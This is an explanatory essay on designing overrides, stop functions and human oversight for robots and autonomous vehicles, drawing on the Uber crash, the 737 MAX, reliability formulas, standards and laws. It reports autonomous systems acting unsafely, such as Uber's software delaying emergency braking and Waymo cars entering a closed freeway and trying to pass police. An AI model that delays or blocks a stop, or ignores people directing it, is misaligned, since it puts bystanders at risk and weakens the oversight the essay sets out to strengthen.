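When the suppression began, it was too late for the car to stop before hitting her, but it could have hit her more slowly. A rough calculation suggests it would have hit her at about 23 miles per hour if it had immediately braked at its maximum of 7 metres per second squared, with the quicker brake response that Uber later allowed.

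Unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. But failing to brake led to a death, so the threshold for braking should have been low. Uber's design also left out milder responses. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have had almost no downside, and slowing gently while the classification kept changing would have added a few seconds to the trip.

Better detection would have helped most. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Uber also removed the suppression and reported no rise in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, so the result is weak evidence about faster roads.

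The car had a second detector, Volvo's collision-avoidance system, which could have served as a check but was inactive while Uber's software drove. Uber later changed the frequency of its radars so that they wouldn't interfere with Volvo's, and kept both systems running.

### The faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an override that acted too readily. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, pushed the nose down when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

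On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 21° higher than its right. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain used an electric switch to bring it back up. Each correction reset MCAS, which could push again five seconds later. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in just over six minutes. The captain largely corrected for this, but after he handed control to the first officer, the corrections were too small and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, an Australian government notice.

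All these activations relied on the same faulty reading, so the twentieth was no better justified than the first. But each push that the pilots didn't fully correct made the aircraft harder to control.

Boeing had underestimated the danger of repeated activation. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed it and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would correct each push. Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", which didn't require the more rigorous analysis required for worse ratings. In its simulator tests of this failure, MCAS moved the tail surface that controls pitch by at most 0.6°, although the final design allowed 2.5° at low speeds. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight cut the system off only after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations.

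MCAS also had a base-rate problem. Airliners don't normally fly at the high angles of attack it was meant for, so even a rare sensor fault could account for a large share of its activations.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, as SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records. Boeing then changed MCAS in three ways, according to FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator:

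- MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5°.
- It acts only once each time the angle rises, and can't act again until the angle has fallen.
- It stops moving the tail surface while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the control column alone.

Under the stopping rule, comparing the sensors raises p, and the limit on movement lowers S. If the sensors disagree, MCAS may now stay off when it should act, which is a reasonable trade because it was designed to keep the control column from feeling too light in rare conditions. Allowing only one activation prevents MCAS from repeatedly acting on one reading as if it were new evidence. A norms override should likewise not repeat an action that a person has just reversed unless it has new evidence.

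### Stopping drunk drivers

A 2021 US law requires a safety standard under which new cars would detect impaired drivers and prevent or limit their driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had to issue the standard within three years, with a possible extension. In a January 2024 notice, NHTSA listed false positives and how a car should respond among the unsolved problems.

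NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, puts the number of driving trips in the United States at 227 billion a year. It warns that even technology that is 99.9% accurate could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors annually. The figure would be higher, because 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million. NHTSA hasn't decided how accurate the technology must be, and it knows of none that is claimed to come close to 99.9%.

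The report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020, or about 1 trip in 1,800. If a detector caught 99.9% of drunk drivers and wrongly flagged 0.1% of sober ones, only about 36% of the drivers it stopped would be drunk. For 90% of them to be drunk, the detector could wrongly flag at most about 1 sober driver in 16,000.

Under the stopping rule, such a detector might still be worthwhile. NHTSA values the deaths in alcohol-related crashes in 2023 at about $165 billion, or roughly $1,300 per drunk trip. With p at 36%, blocking a trip is worthwhile if it costs less than about $470, which is more than most taxi fares. At 99% accuracy, p falls to about 5% and the limit to about $70. These figures assume that a blocked driver doesn't take another car.

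An average also hides the trips that matter most, such as a sober parent driving a child to hospital. Hoodline's *D.C. Pushes Car Kill Switch Plan* (2026) reports that opponents of the law raise this danger, along with surveillance and false alarms. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to cut off the rule's funding.

The threshold should depend on the response as well as the test's accuracy. NHTSA thinks that keeping a parked car from moving is likely to be effective, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious consequences. S is higher when the car is moving, so the system needs either stronger evidence or a milder response.

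### When people disagree about the norm

Everyone can agree, at least in principle, on whether a driver is over the legal limit, but many social norms are less settled. Suppose a care robot is about to tell a woman that her father has fallen, although he asked it not to. Some people would call this a breach of confidence and others a duty, so they would disagree about whether an override that stopped the robot was a false stop.

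The patent's scoring could make this worse, because it lets the core treat an "unexpected" action as a failure even if nobody would be harmed. The action may be a good solution that the test's author didn't think of, or the author may come from a community with different norms. Arnold and Scheutz accept that some harmful acts are justified exceptions, such as carrying a child with a broken leg to a doctor. They don't want the AI to decide what counts as an exception, so people have to write the exceptions into the tests.

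One way to handle disagreement is to multiply p by the share of people who consider the act a violation. If half of them do, the probability must be twice as high to trigger the override. But a headcount can be unfair to the people who would be harmed. If 90% of the people on a ward don't mind a robot filming there, the other 10% may be the patients it films undressed, and their objections should count for more.

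It is safer to halt the robot only over norms that the law settles or that nearly everyone affected insists on. For disputed norms, the override can block the single action and refer the question to a person. In the father's case, the robot could ask him again or tell a nurse.

People may also agree on the norm but disagree about the costs. Arnold and Scheutz ask what level of risk would justify a shutdown but don't give one. If the AI's developers write the tests and the shutdown script, as the patent suggests, they will in practice set much of S and H. They have a reason to set the threshold too high, because false stops are frequent and annoy their customers, while missed violations are rare and often hurt other people. Uber, for instance, would have had to deal with needless braking in its own tests, but a pedestrian bore the risk of late braking.

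A hospital could instead ask patients, nurses, managers and the robot's maker for their own values of S and H. Suppose the resulting thresholds for a halt range from 2% to 40%. A single failed test, at 0.94%, is below all of them, and two independent failures, at 90%, are above all of them. The groups would then agree to keep the robot running after one failure and halt it after two, and the hospital would have to settle only the cases between 2% and 40%. More testing can't resolve the dispute about the father's fall in this way, because it would only confirm what the robot was about to tell his daughter.

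## Making the override work when the robot's controller fails

A correct test result is useless if the computer that has to act on it has crashed. The fault that causes a robot's bad decisions may also disable the override, and this is more likely the more hardware and software the override shares with the robot's controller.

### Where to put the override

Suppose the rescue robot's main computer, which runs the AI, freezes while the robot is walking. Designers could have put the override in any of five places:

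| Place | Faults it survives | Faults it shares with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI's own program | Bad decisions, while the program keeps running | Crashes of the program, operating system or processor, and loss of power |
| Beneath the AI's virtual machine | Crashes of the AI and its operating system | Faults in the processor, memory, sensors or power supply |
| On a separate safety controller on board | Any crash or hardware fault in the main computer | Faults in any sensors, wiring, motors or battery that both use |
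| Off the robot, connected by radio | Any fault in the main computer, if the receiver can act on the motors without it | Faults in the robot's motors and battery; the radio link can also fail by itself |
| In the power supply | Any fault in the robot's software or computers | Mechanical faults, such as a worn brake |

Early Simplex designs ran the complex controller, the backup and the switch between them on one processor. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) pointed out that even a safeguard whose code has been formally proved correct is then vulnerable to errors in the operating system and the processor, which can stop that code from running. Their solution, as *S3A* (2012) describes it, moves the backup and the switch to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task, and leaves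 the complex controller on an ordinary processor.

*Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) proposes a cheaper remedy, which needs only one processor and restarts the whole system after a fault. This suits a machine that can safely coast while its computer restarts, but not a humanoid, which would fall over before the restart finished.

The ethical core is better protected than a safeguard inside the AI's program, but less protected than one with its own hardware. In the patent application *Systems and methods for ensuring safe, norm-conforming and ethical behavior*, Scheutz and Arnold suggest that the computer's start-up firmware could launch the core, which would then run without an operating system, so a crash of the AI's operating system wouldn't affect it. But the core uses the same processor and sensors as the AI, and it removes the AI by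 sending a request to the software that manages the virtual machines. If that software has crashed, the request may fail. They also describe a version with a separate chip, but the chip works by instructing the main processor, so it wouldn't work if that processor failed.

In some versions, only the computer's power button can stop the core. Pressing it also disables the controller that would have set a casualty down, so a bystander who pressed it in alarm could cause the fall that the design was meant to prevent.

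A separate safety controller on board, like Digit's, avoids most of these problems. It should have its own small battery and its own sensors for whatever its exit plan depends on, such as joint angles, balance and contact. Otherwise, dust on one camera could blind both the AI and the override. The two computers should also receive software updates separately, because one faulty update could disable both.

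An override in the power supply works best as a last resort, backing up a safety controller that can bring the robot to a better end state than a power cut would. Because the switch that cuts the power can weld shut, engineers often put two in series so that either can break the circuit.

### Signals that have to keep arriving

An override can stop a robot by sending a stop command, or by no longer sending a repeated signal, called a heartbeat, that permits the robot to continue. In the second design, a watchdog timer on the receiving side triggers the stop if no heartbeat arrives in time. In an example from NI (2012), a maker of control hardware, an FPGA acts as the watchdog for the main controller and stores a safe setting for every output, so the outputs remain predictable when the controller fails.

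Suppose a radio link is down 0.1% of the time, or 86 seconds a day. If the override works by sending a stop command, the link will be down for about 1 command in 1,000. If the robot instead needs a heartbeat, a regular signal that lets it keep moving, it will stop whenever the link fails. But it will also stop when nobody needs it to, about 17 times a day if each outage lasts five seconds.

The watchdog can ignore brief gaps, at the cost of reacting later. Suppose the override sends 20 heartbeats a second and the link loses 1% of them at random:

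| Missing heartbeats in a row before a stop | Needless stops | Longest silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 170 a day | 0.10 s |
| 3 | About 12 a week | 0.15 s |
| 4 | About one every two months | 0.20 s |

Waiting for four lost signals is clearly worthwhile here. In the hospital corridor, the robot and the person approach each other at 3.1 metres per second, so the distance between them shrinks by only 0.6 metres in 0.2 seconds. But real losses come in bursts. If a lift's steel doors block the signal for 20 seconds, no reasonable waiting time will cover the gap.

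The response should therefore depend on which link has failed. A wire between the onboard safety controller and the motors rarely loses messages, so a short gap is good evidence of a fault and justifies an immediate stop. When a radio link drops, the robot can slow down and follow an exit plan stored on board. Cutting its power instead could make it fall, as happened to Digit when it lost its external controller.

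A heartbeat shows only that its sender is running. If a separate timer sends it, the heartbeat can continue after the norms monitor has frozen. The monitor should therefore send each heartbeat itself, and only after completing a new check. Each heartbeat needs a sequence number and a timestamp so the receiver can reject messages that the network has delayed or repeated.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, adds rules for such messages. According to ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an article by a member of the standard's committee, the rules focus on the "black channel" approach, in which designers assume that the network may lose, delay or corrupt any message and make the devices at both ends detect these errors.

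### When the robot has to keep working after a fault

A fail-safe system goes into a safe state when a fault occurs. A robot that can't do so immediately, such as one carrying a patient downstairs, needs to be fail-operational, which means it keeps working despite the fault, at least until it reaches a safe state.

The backup has to take over before the robot loses its balance or its grip. *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* describes a prototype in which one unit takes over an essential function when another fails. The prototype detected the failure, activated the fallback and restored the controller's stored values within five milliseconds. In the pole model of a humanoid, a lean of 2° grows by less than a thousandth of a degree in that time. But the prototype had only 256 bits to restore, and a balance controller would probably have far more. This is another reason to keep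 the backup running all the time.

Designers can limit the cost of backup systems by working out what the robot has to do after a fault, and for how long. A rescue robot's backup has to hold a person, walk slowly to the nearest landing and lower them, which may take a minute. It doesn't need a second AI that can search for casualties. A second computer won't help if a shoulder motor burns out, so the arms also need brakes that hold without power and enough strength in the remaining joints to lower the person.

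### How often the override fails when needed

An override can break without anyone noticing. A power switch that has welded shut looks like a working one until the robot has to stop. Engineers measure this risk as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the override doesn't work when it's needed.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that nothing detects, and T the time between inspections. The chance of such a failure between two inspections is about λT. On average it happens halfway through the interval and lasts for the remaining T/2, so the override is out of action for this fraction of the time:

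λT/2

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and an inspection every 8,760 hours (one year), the result is about 0.0044. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, four or five would be working without a functioning override at any given moment.

The formula covers one channel, meaning a single set of components that can carry out the stop. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, divide a safety function into sensors, logic and the devices that act, and add up their probabilities of failure on demand, because a failure in any of them defeats the function. If each probability is 0.0044, the total is 0.013. Duplicating only the safety controller has a limited effect, because the sensor and the power switch still contribute nearly 0.009.

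A robot shouldn't operate while its override is being repaired, because repairs can add more to the risk of the override failing than hidden faults do. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a system with two channels at the same failure rate, where a repair takes a month. If staff disconnect both channels during the repair and keep the machine running, the probability of failure on demand rises by about 0.0015. That is more than 50 times the contribution from undetected faults in two independent channels.

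### Why a second channel helps less than expected

Suppose a second, identical channel can also stop the robot, so the override fails only if both are broken. If their failures are independent, the chance that both have failed by time t is about (λt)². Averaged over the interval between inspections, this gives

(λT)²/3

or about 0.000026, a 170-fold improvement over one channel.

But one cause can disable both channels, such as water in the casing or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. Let β be the share of failures with a common cause. The probability of failure on demand becomes

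((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The common-cause term has the same form as the formula for one channel, because against these failures the robot in effect has only one. With β at 5%, it accounts for about 90% of the total:

| Common-cause share | Probability of failure on demand | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000026 | 170-fold |
| 5% | 0.00024 | 18-fold |
| 12% | 0.00055 | 8-fold |
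| 20% | 0.00089 | 5-fold |

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest that 11% to 20% of failures have a common cause, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The share was 12% for emergency shutdown valves and 20% for fire dampers. These figures don't transfer directly to robots, because they varied widely between installations and robots work in other conditions, but a robot designer who assumes 5% still needs evidence for it.

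More frequent inspections reduce common-cause failures as well as independent ones. Inspecting one channel monthly lowers the figure to about 0.00037, nearly as much as adding a second channel with a 5% common-cause share would. With two channels inspected monthly, the figure is about 0.000018.

If either of two channels can stop the robot, a fault in one can halt it needlessly. For a robot that has to keep working, designers can use three channels and stop it only when at least two agree. With a 5% common-cause share and yearly inspections, the probability of failure on demand is then about 0.00029, slightly worse than the 0.00024 for two channels. However, no single faulty channel can stop the robot or keep it moving.

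None of these formulas covers software well, because bugs don't cause failures at random. Two copies of the same program will make the same mistake when they receive the same input, so their common-cause share is close to 100%. According to ELE Times, such built-in faults are a greater concern than random hardware failures in complex technology. For systems that learn, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends functional redundancy, which means using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A camera and a pressure pad are less likely to miss the same person than two cameras are.

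### Performance levels and stop functions

A probability of failure on demand suits an override that acts less than once a year. For functions that act more often, engineers count dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, uses this rate to define performance levels from a, the least reliable, to e:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
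|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The level also depends on how the circuit is built, how many of its own faults it detects, and how well it resists failures of several parts from a single cause.

ISO 10218:2025 sets a default level for each stop function in a robot installation. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the emergency stop, which a person triggers, needs level c. The protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain triggers, needs level d. Designers may choose another level if they carry out a detailed risk assessment.

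A norms override acts automatically, as a protective stop does, so level d is a sensible starting point. The standard also requires a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift, and this stop must not release the load unintentionally. A normal stop is a closer fit if the robot's copy has failed in simulation and nobody is in immediate danger.

The previous edition of ISO 10218 required level d with a structure that usually meant two channels. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) says that under the revision, one channel may be enough if its dangerous failures stay below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is about one every 260 years for a single robot, or four a year among 1,000 robots working around the clock. According to ELE Times, a single channel could achieve this with a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years if its self-tests detected 90% of those failures. The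 article comes from Analog Devices, a chip maker that stands to gain from simpler designs. Its argument is sound for random faults, but a single channel has no backup if its design is wrong.

In September 2026 the European Union recognised both parts of ISO 10218:2025 as a way to show compliance with its machinery law. The rescue robot can't rely on them, because ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare robots, robots that lift people, and robots used in places open to the public.

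A performance level rates how reliably a function works, not whether it is the right function. A power cut rated at level d is very reliable, but it will make a robot that is carrying a casualty drop them. The *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (IEEE 7009), published by the engineering association IEEE in 2024, is broader. It includes procedures for measuring and certifying a whole system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. Designers could apply it to the state the robot ends up in as well as the circuits that put it there.

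### A reliable chain can carry a wrong verdict

Certifying the chain from the verdict to the motors shows that the robot will probably stop when the override receives a "fail", but not whether that verdict was correct.

Suppose the norms test catches 95% of violations, as in the earlier example, and a single channel with yearly inspections carries out the stop. The system misses a violation if the test misses it, or if the test catches it and the override then fails:

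0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0044 ≈ 5.4%

A second channel with a 5% common-cause share makes the override 18 times as reliable, but the system still misses about 5.02% of violations. It would miss 5% even with perfect hardware, because the test detects only 95% of violations. Raising the test's sensitivity to 96% would prevent more than twice as many misses as adding the second channel. The hardware would also carry out false stops as dependably as correct ones.

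Certifying the norms test itself would take a different kind of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the test misses at most 1 violation in 1,000, engineers would have to run it on about 3,000 independent examples of violations without a miss. The examples would have to resemble what the robot will meet in use. People would also have to agree that each example is a violation, and adding more examples would not produce that agreement when the norm is disputed.

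### Standards for AI in safety functions

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) adopts unchanged a technical report that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the same year. It describes several ways to build a safe system around an AI, including a backup that doesn't use AI and a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within limits. A monitor may itself use AI, but its designers then have to consider how independent it is of the system it monitors.

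That independence is easy to lose. One option in the report is to train a simpler network on the main model's output and use it as a monitor, but that network could also learn the main model's mistakes. The report's suggestions for making redundant AI systems more diverse include separate teams, training data, sensors and labelling rules. Separate labelling rules would particularly help a norms test, because two groups of people who define "rough handling" differently are less likely to overlook the same case.

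ISO and IEC are turning the technical report, which only offers guidance, into a technical specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, the specification covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. An ethical core without machine learning would be a conventional function guarding an AI. A large model that approves a robot's plans would be AI inside a safety function, and its makers would have to justify the model's own performance.

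The specification is still in development. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which will contain the requirements, entered the work programme in May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, a collection of examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

Agility Robotics, which contributes to the specification, wants it to require measuring how often an AI fails and monitoring the AI after deployment in case its performance declines. The company has a direct interest in the outcome because its Digit 5 robot uses AI, running on an onboard NVIDIA computer, to detect people.

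A norms test that keeps learning after approval is a further problem because, according to the 2024 report, continuous learning moves a system away from the behaviour that engineers tested. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* notes that the final drafts of the robot standard didn't support self-developing AI in safety functions. Until a standard supports it, designers should freeze the test's software before approval and repeat the evaluation whenever they change it.

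## Deciding who may trigger and lift an override

An override with certified hardware will carry out a foolish command as dependably as a sensible one, so designers have to decide whose commands it accepts. They have four separate powers to assign:

- triggering a stop
- blocking a stop that the override has begun or is about to begin
- commanding the robot while its AI is disconnected
- letting the AI resume work

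Nobody needs all four. A person who wrongly triggers a stop usually causes a delay, but one who wrongly lets the AI resume may put a dangerous robot back among people. Many people should be able to stop a robot, and few should be able to restart it. For a care robot in a hospital, where the operator is whoever is supervising it at the time and the owner is the hospital, a reasonable division might be:

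| Party | Trigger a stop | Block a stop | Command the stopped robot | Let the AI resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | Yes | No | Only through the stored exit plan | Only after a mild measure, such as slowing down |
| Operator | Yes | Briefly, if beside the robot | Yes, at low speed | Only with a second person's approval |
| Bystander | Yes, for the robot in front of them | No | Only to free someone | No |
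| Owner | Yes | No | Through trained staff | Yes, after an investigation |
| Maker | Yes, for a known fault | No | By advising staff | Confirms the repair but can't approve alone |
| Regulator | Yes, for a whole fleet | No | Only to clear an area in an emergency | Sets conditions after serious incidents |

### Triggering a stop

The automatic test reacts faster than a person and isn't affected by boredom, but it catches only the kinds of violation its designers thought of. Bystanders can catch some of the others by noticing a trapped sleeve or a frightened patient that no sensor registers. They may also press the button by mistake or for fun. If such presses stopped each robot for two minutes twice a week, a robot on duty around the clock would lose about 0.04% of its working time, which is a small loss for the extra protection.

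A needless stop does more harm if the robot is carrying someone. A bystander's button should start the exit plan for whatever the robot is doing and let the fallback controller select the end state. A switch that cuts all power at once should be behind a cover and reserved for trained staff.

An operator who is uneasy but has seen nothing definite can order a test instead of an override, as Scheutz and Arnold allow in *Systems and methods for ensuring safe, norm-conforming and ethical behavior*. With the error rates given earlier, if one in 1,000 of operators' suspicions is correct, about half of the failures in those tests would reflect a real violation, compared with under 1% in routine tests.

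The maker may learn of a fault before the owner, because it sees reports from other hospitals. But if the maker halts every robot at once, the robots may block corridors, as Baidu's taxis blocked roads in Wuhan. It's better to stop idle robots first and the rest in batches, unless people are in immediate danger.

### Blocking a stop

If a nurse sees that the fallback controller is about to lower a patient onto a drip stand, she needs a button on the robot that freezes the movement while she holds it. When she lets go, the controller should move to the next exit state in its ranking rather than repeat the movement she rejected.

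Her block applies to one movement and leaves the AI disconnected. If blocking a stop also reconnected the AI, she would have to choose between letting the patient land badly and giving control back to a robot that has just failed its test. The AI itself should not be able to block a stop. The driving software in Uber's test car could delay emergency braking for a second, which shows the danger.

The owner and the maker can't block a stop in this scheme, because they lose money when robots stand idle and usually can't see what is happening around the robot. The hospital can still change the test's threshold, but it should do so in advance and in writing.

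### Commanding a stopped robot

Someone may have to move a halted robot out of a doorway or make it release a patient's arm. The person beside it is usually the best one to do this, using simple controls while the fallback controller still limits speed and force.

California's rules for driverless vehicles include access to manual override systems for first responders, and licensing and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, according to the California DMV's announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can also order companies to clear an area, and the companies must direct their vehicles to leave within two minutes. A car with a pedestrian trapped underneath shouldn't obey such an order, so designers need to rank the rule against moving over a person above any command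 to leave.

### The limits of human supervision

A human supervisor is too slow to prevent many collisions. In the hospital corridor, the robot with the quick automatic verdict used 3.1 metres of the gap between it and the approaching person. If a supervisor needs two seconds to notice the danger and press a button, and the other stages take the same time, the robot uses about 8.4 metres. If the supervisor has also looked away for five seconds, it uses nearly 24 metres.

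People find it hard to keep watching when almost nothing goes wrong. The operator of Uber's test car had only one vehicle to watch but was streaming a television show. A supervisor who sees 100 false alarms for each real one also learns, correctly, that each alarm is probably false.

Supervising several robots adds a queue. Suppose each robot needs help about once an hour, at random times, and each call takes two minutes on average, with some much longer than others. If λ is the number of calls per minute and μ is the number a supervisor can handle per minute, the average wait is

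λ / (μ(μ − λ))

| Robots per supervisor | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait | Calls that wait more than 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 24 seconds | 14% |
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute | 28% |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 61% |
| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes | 92% |

With 30 robots, calls arrive as fast as one person can handle them, and the queue keeps growing. Thirty seconds is a useful benchmark because the California DMV requires companies to respond to first responders' calls within that time.

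Callers wait less when supervisors share robots. The average wait is 15 seconds when two people jointly supervise 20 robots, compared with a minute when each supervises 10 separately. But the formula applies only when robots need help independently of one another. If one fault stops 100 robots at once, five supervisors will need 40 minutes to work through the calls.

Human supervisors are therefore more useful for harm that develops slowly, and for deciding what to do with a robot that has already stopped.

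### Arkin's operator override

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots can wrongly allow an action or wrongly block one, so he gave its operator two kinds of override. *Ethical Robots*, a Communications of the ACM article based on an interview with Arkin, describes them as parts of a "responsibility advisor" that works alongside the governor.

The negative override forbids an attack that the governor would permit. Arkin compares it to "a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". The positive override permits an attack that the governor has forbidden, and it involves more steps:

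1. The advisor tells the operator why the robot is refusing to attack.
2. Two people have to sign off on the use of the weapon.
3. Military lawyers receive a message so that they can review the decision afterwards.

The difference makes sense because a mistaken negative override usually lets a target escape, while a mistaken positive one may kill civilians. The two signatures also show who is responsible for the decision. An operator who insists on the attack already knows the robot's objection, so they can't later claim that they didn't realise the attack might be illegal. Arkin hopes the prospect of review will discourage soldiers from ordering illegal attacks.

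However, the review can't help people who have already died, and a junior soldier may sign because a superior has. The negative override, a button that forbids any action, can also do more harm on a robot with duties to carry out. It could stop a care robot from calling for help, so the hospital should record its use as carefully as Arkin's design records a positive override.

The US Army Research Office funded the work with $300,000 over three years. Arkin said he didn't know whether the Defense Department would use the design.

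### Whether anyone should overrule a failed norms test

There is a strong case for letting people overrule a failed test when the failure is only weak evidence of a violation. In the earlier example, the chance that the violation is real after one failed test is less than 1%. Suppose an approver reviews each case and releases 90% of the robots flagged by mistake and 10% of those flagged correctly. Only about 0.1% of the released robots would then be about to violate a norm.

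After two independent failures the chance of a real violation is 90%, and the same approver does much worse:

| Who approves | Released robots that would commit a real violation |
|---|---|
| One person | 50% |
| Two people who judge independently | 10% |
| Two people, where the second simply copies the first half the time | 37% |

Requiring two signatures is useful only if the second person looks at the evidence before learning what the first decided. Ideally, the two people also report to different managers.

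Even a 10% chance of a violation that would injure somebody may be too high. In that case, nobody should be able to put the AI back in charge on the spot. If the task can't wait, a person can do it or control the robot manually. For example, if a robot halts in front of a fire door, staff need to move it, but they can do that without its AI.

Whether a robot has failed a test sometimes depends on whether someone consented. A norm against filming undressed patients protects the patient, so she can waive it for a video that her physiotherapist needs. The nurse, the hospital and the robot's maker can't waive it for her just because the film would be convenient. When a norm protects someone who can be asked, that person's permission should count for more than the operator's rank. Only the law or an independent body should be able to relax a norm that protects people who can't be asked, such as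 pedestrians.

Each permission should cover one action and expire within minutes, because a permission that stays in force gradually becomes a rule change that nobody has reviewed.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system can stop it with a button or similar procedure, understand its limits and notice unexpected behaviour. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

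The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification. Article 14 does not specify who may restart a stopped robot or whether a bystander should have a stop button.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I has until 2 August 2028, according to Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*. Robot makers should check how the amended Act treats machinery before relying on either date.

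The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and is more specific about controls. Its Annex III includes these requirements:

- An emergency stop must work in every operating mode and end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks.
- Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible.
- Restarting after a stop requires a deliberate action on a control. A machine in automatic mode may restart without one only if that creates no hazard.
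- Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person stop and start them remotely or move them to a safe position. That person must be able to see the working area, directly or through a camera, and the machine can't operate while the function is inactive.
- A machine whose behaviour evolves by itself must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

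If stopping a robot made it drop a patient it was holding, the stop would be hard to reconcile with the phrase "without creating additional risks".

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

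All three texts give people a way to stop the machine. Only the Machinery Regulation has detailed rules on restarting it, and those rules concern unexpected movement. A robot could comply and still return to work with the same AI that failed its norms test.

### China's proposed switch for emotions

On 2 December 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (工业和信息化部) proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethics. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December. The standards are still at the planning stage, so their requirements may change.

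*China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) describes an ethics standard that would cover robots that work closely with people, such as in childcare and elderly care. Users could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch and would have to agree before any intimate physical contact. Whenever it is on, the robot would have to make clear that it is a robot, and it couldn't encourage emotional dependence.

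The emotional switch and the motion stop should be separate controls that look different. Turning off simulated affection needn't affect the motors, so the robot could go on walking or lifting. A woman who is tired of a robot's endearments shouldn't have to interrupt it while it is lifting her husband out of the bath. A motion stop may leave the robot talking, which is useful if it has to reassure a patient while it holds them. Rules on stopping movement would fit more naturally in another of the nine standards, which covers mechanical safety.

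Users can safely be allowed to turn the emotional mode off, but letting them turn it back on without anyone else's agreement is harder to justify. If an override disabled the mode because the robot was making the user dependent on it, that user may be the person most eager to restore it. A relative or carer could share the decision, although an adult who understands the risk has a strong claim to decide for themselves.

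The standard would also assign duties to developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an ethics incident to whoever was responsible.

### California's freeway ban on Waymo

A regulator can restrict a whole fleet without shutting it down. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo, the driverless taxi company, from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways.

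*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes the two incidents that prompted the order. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down.

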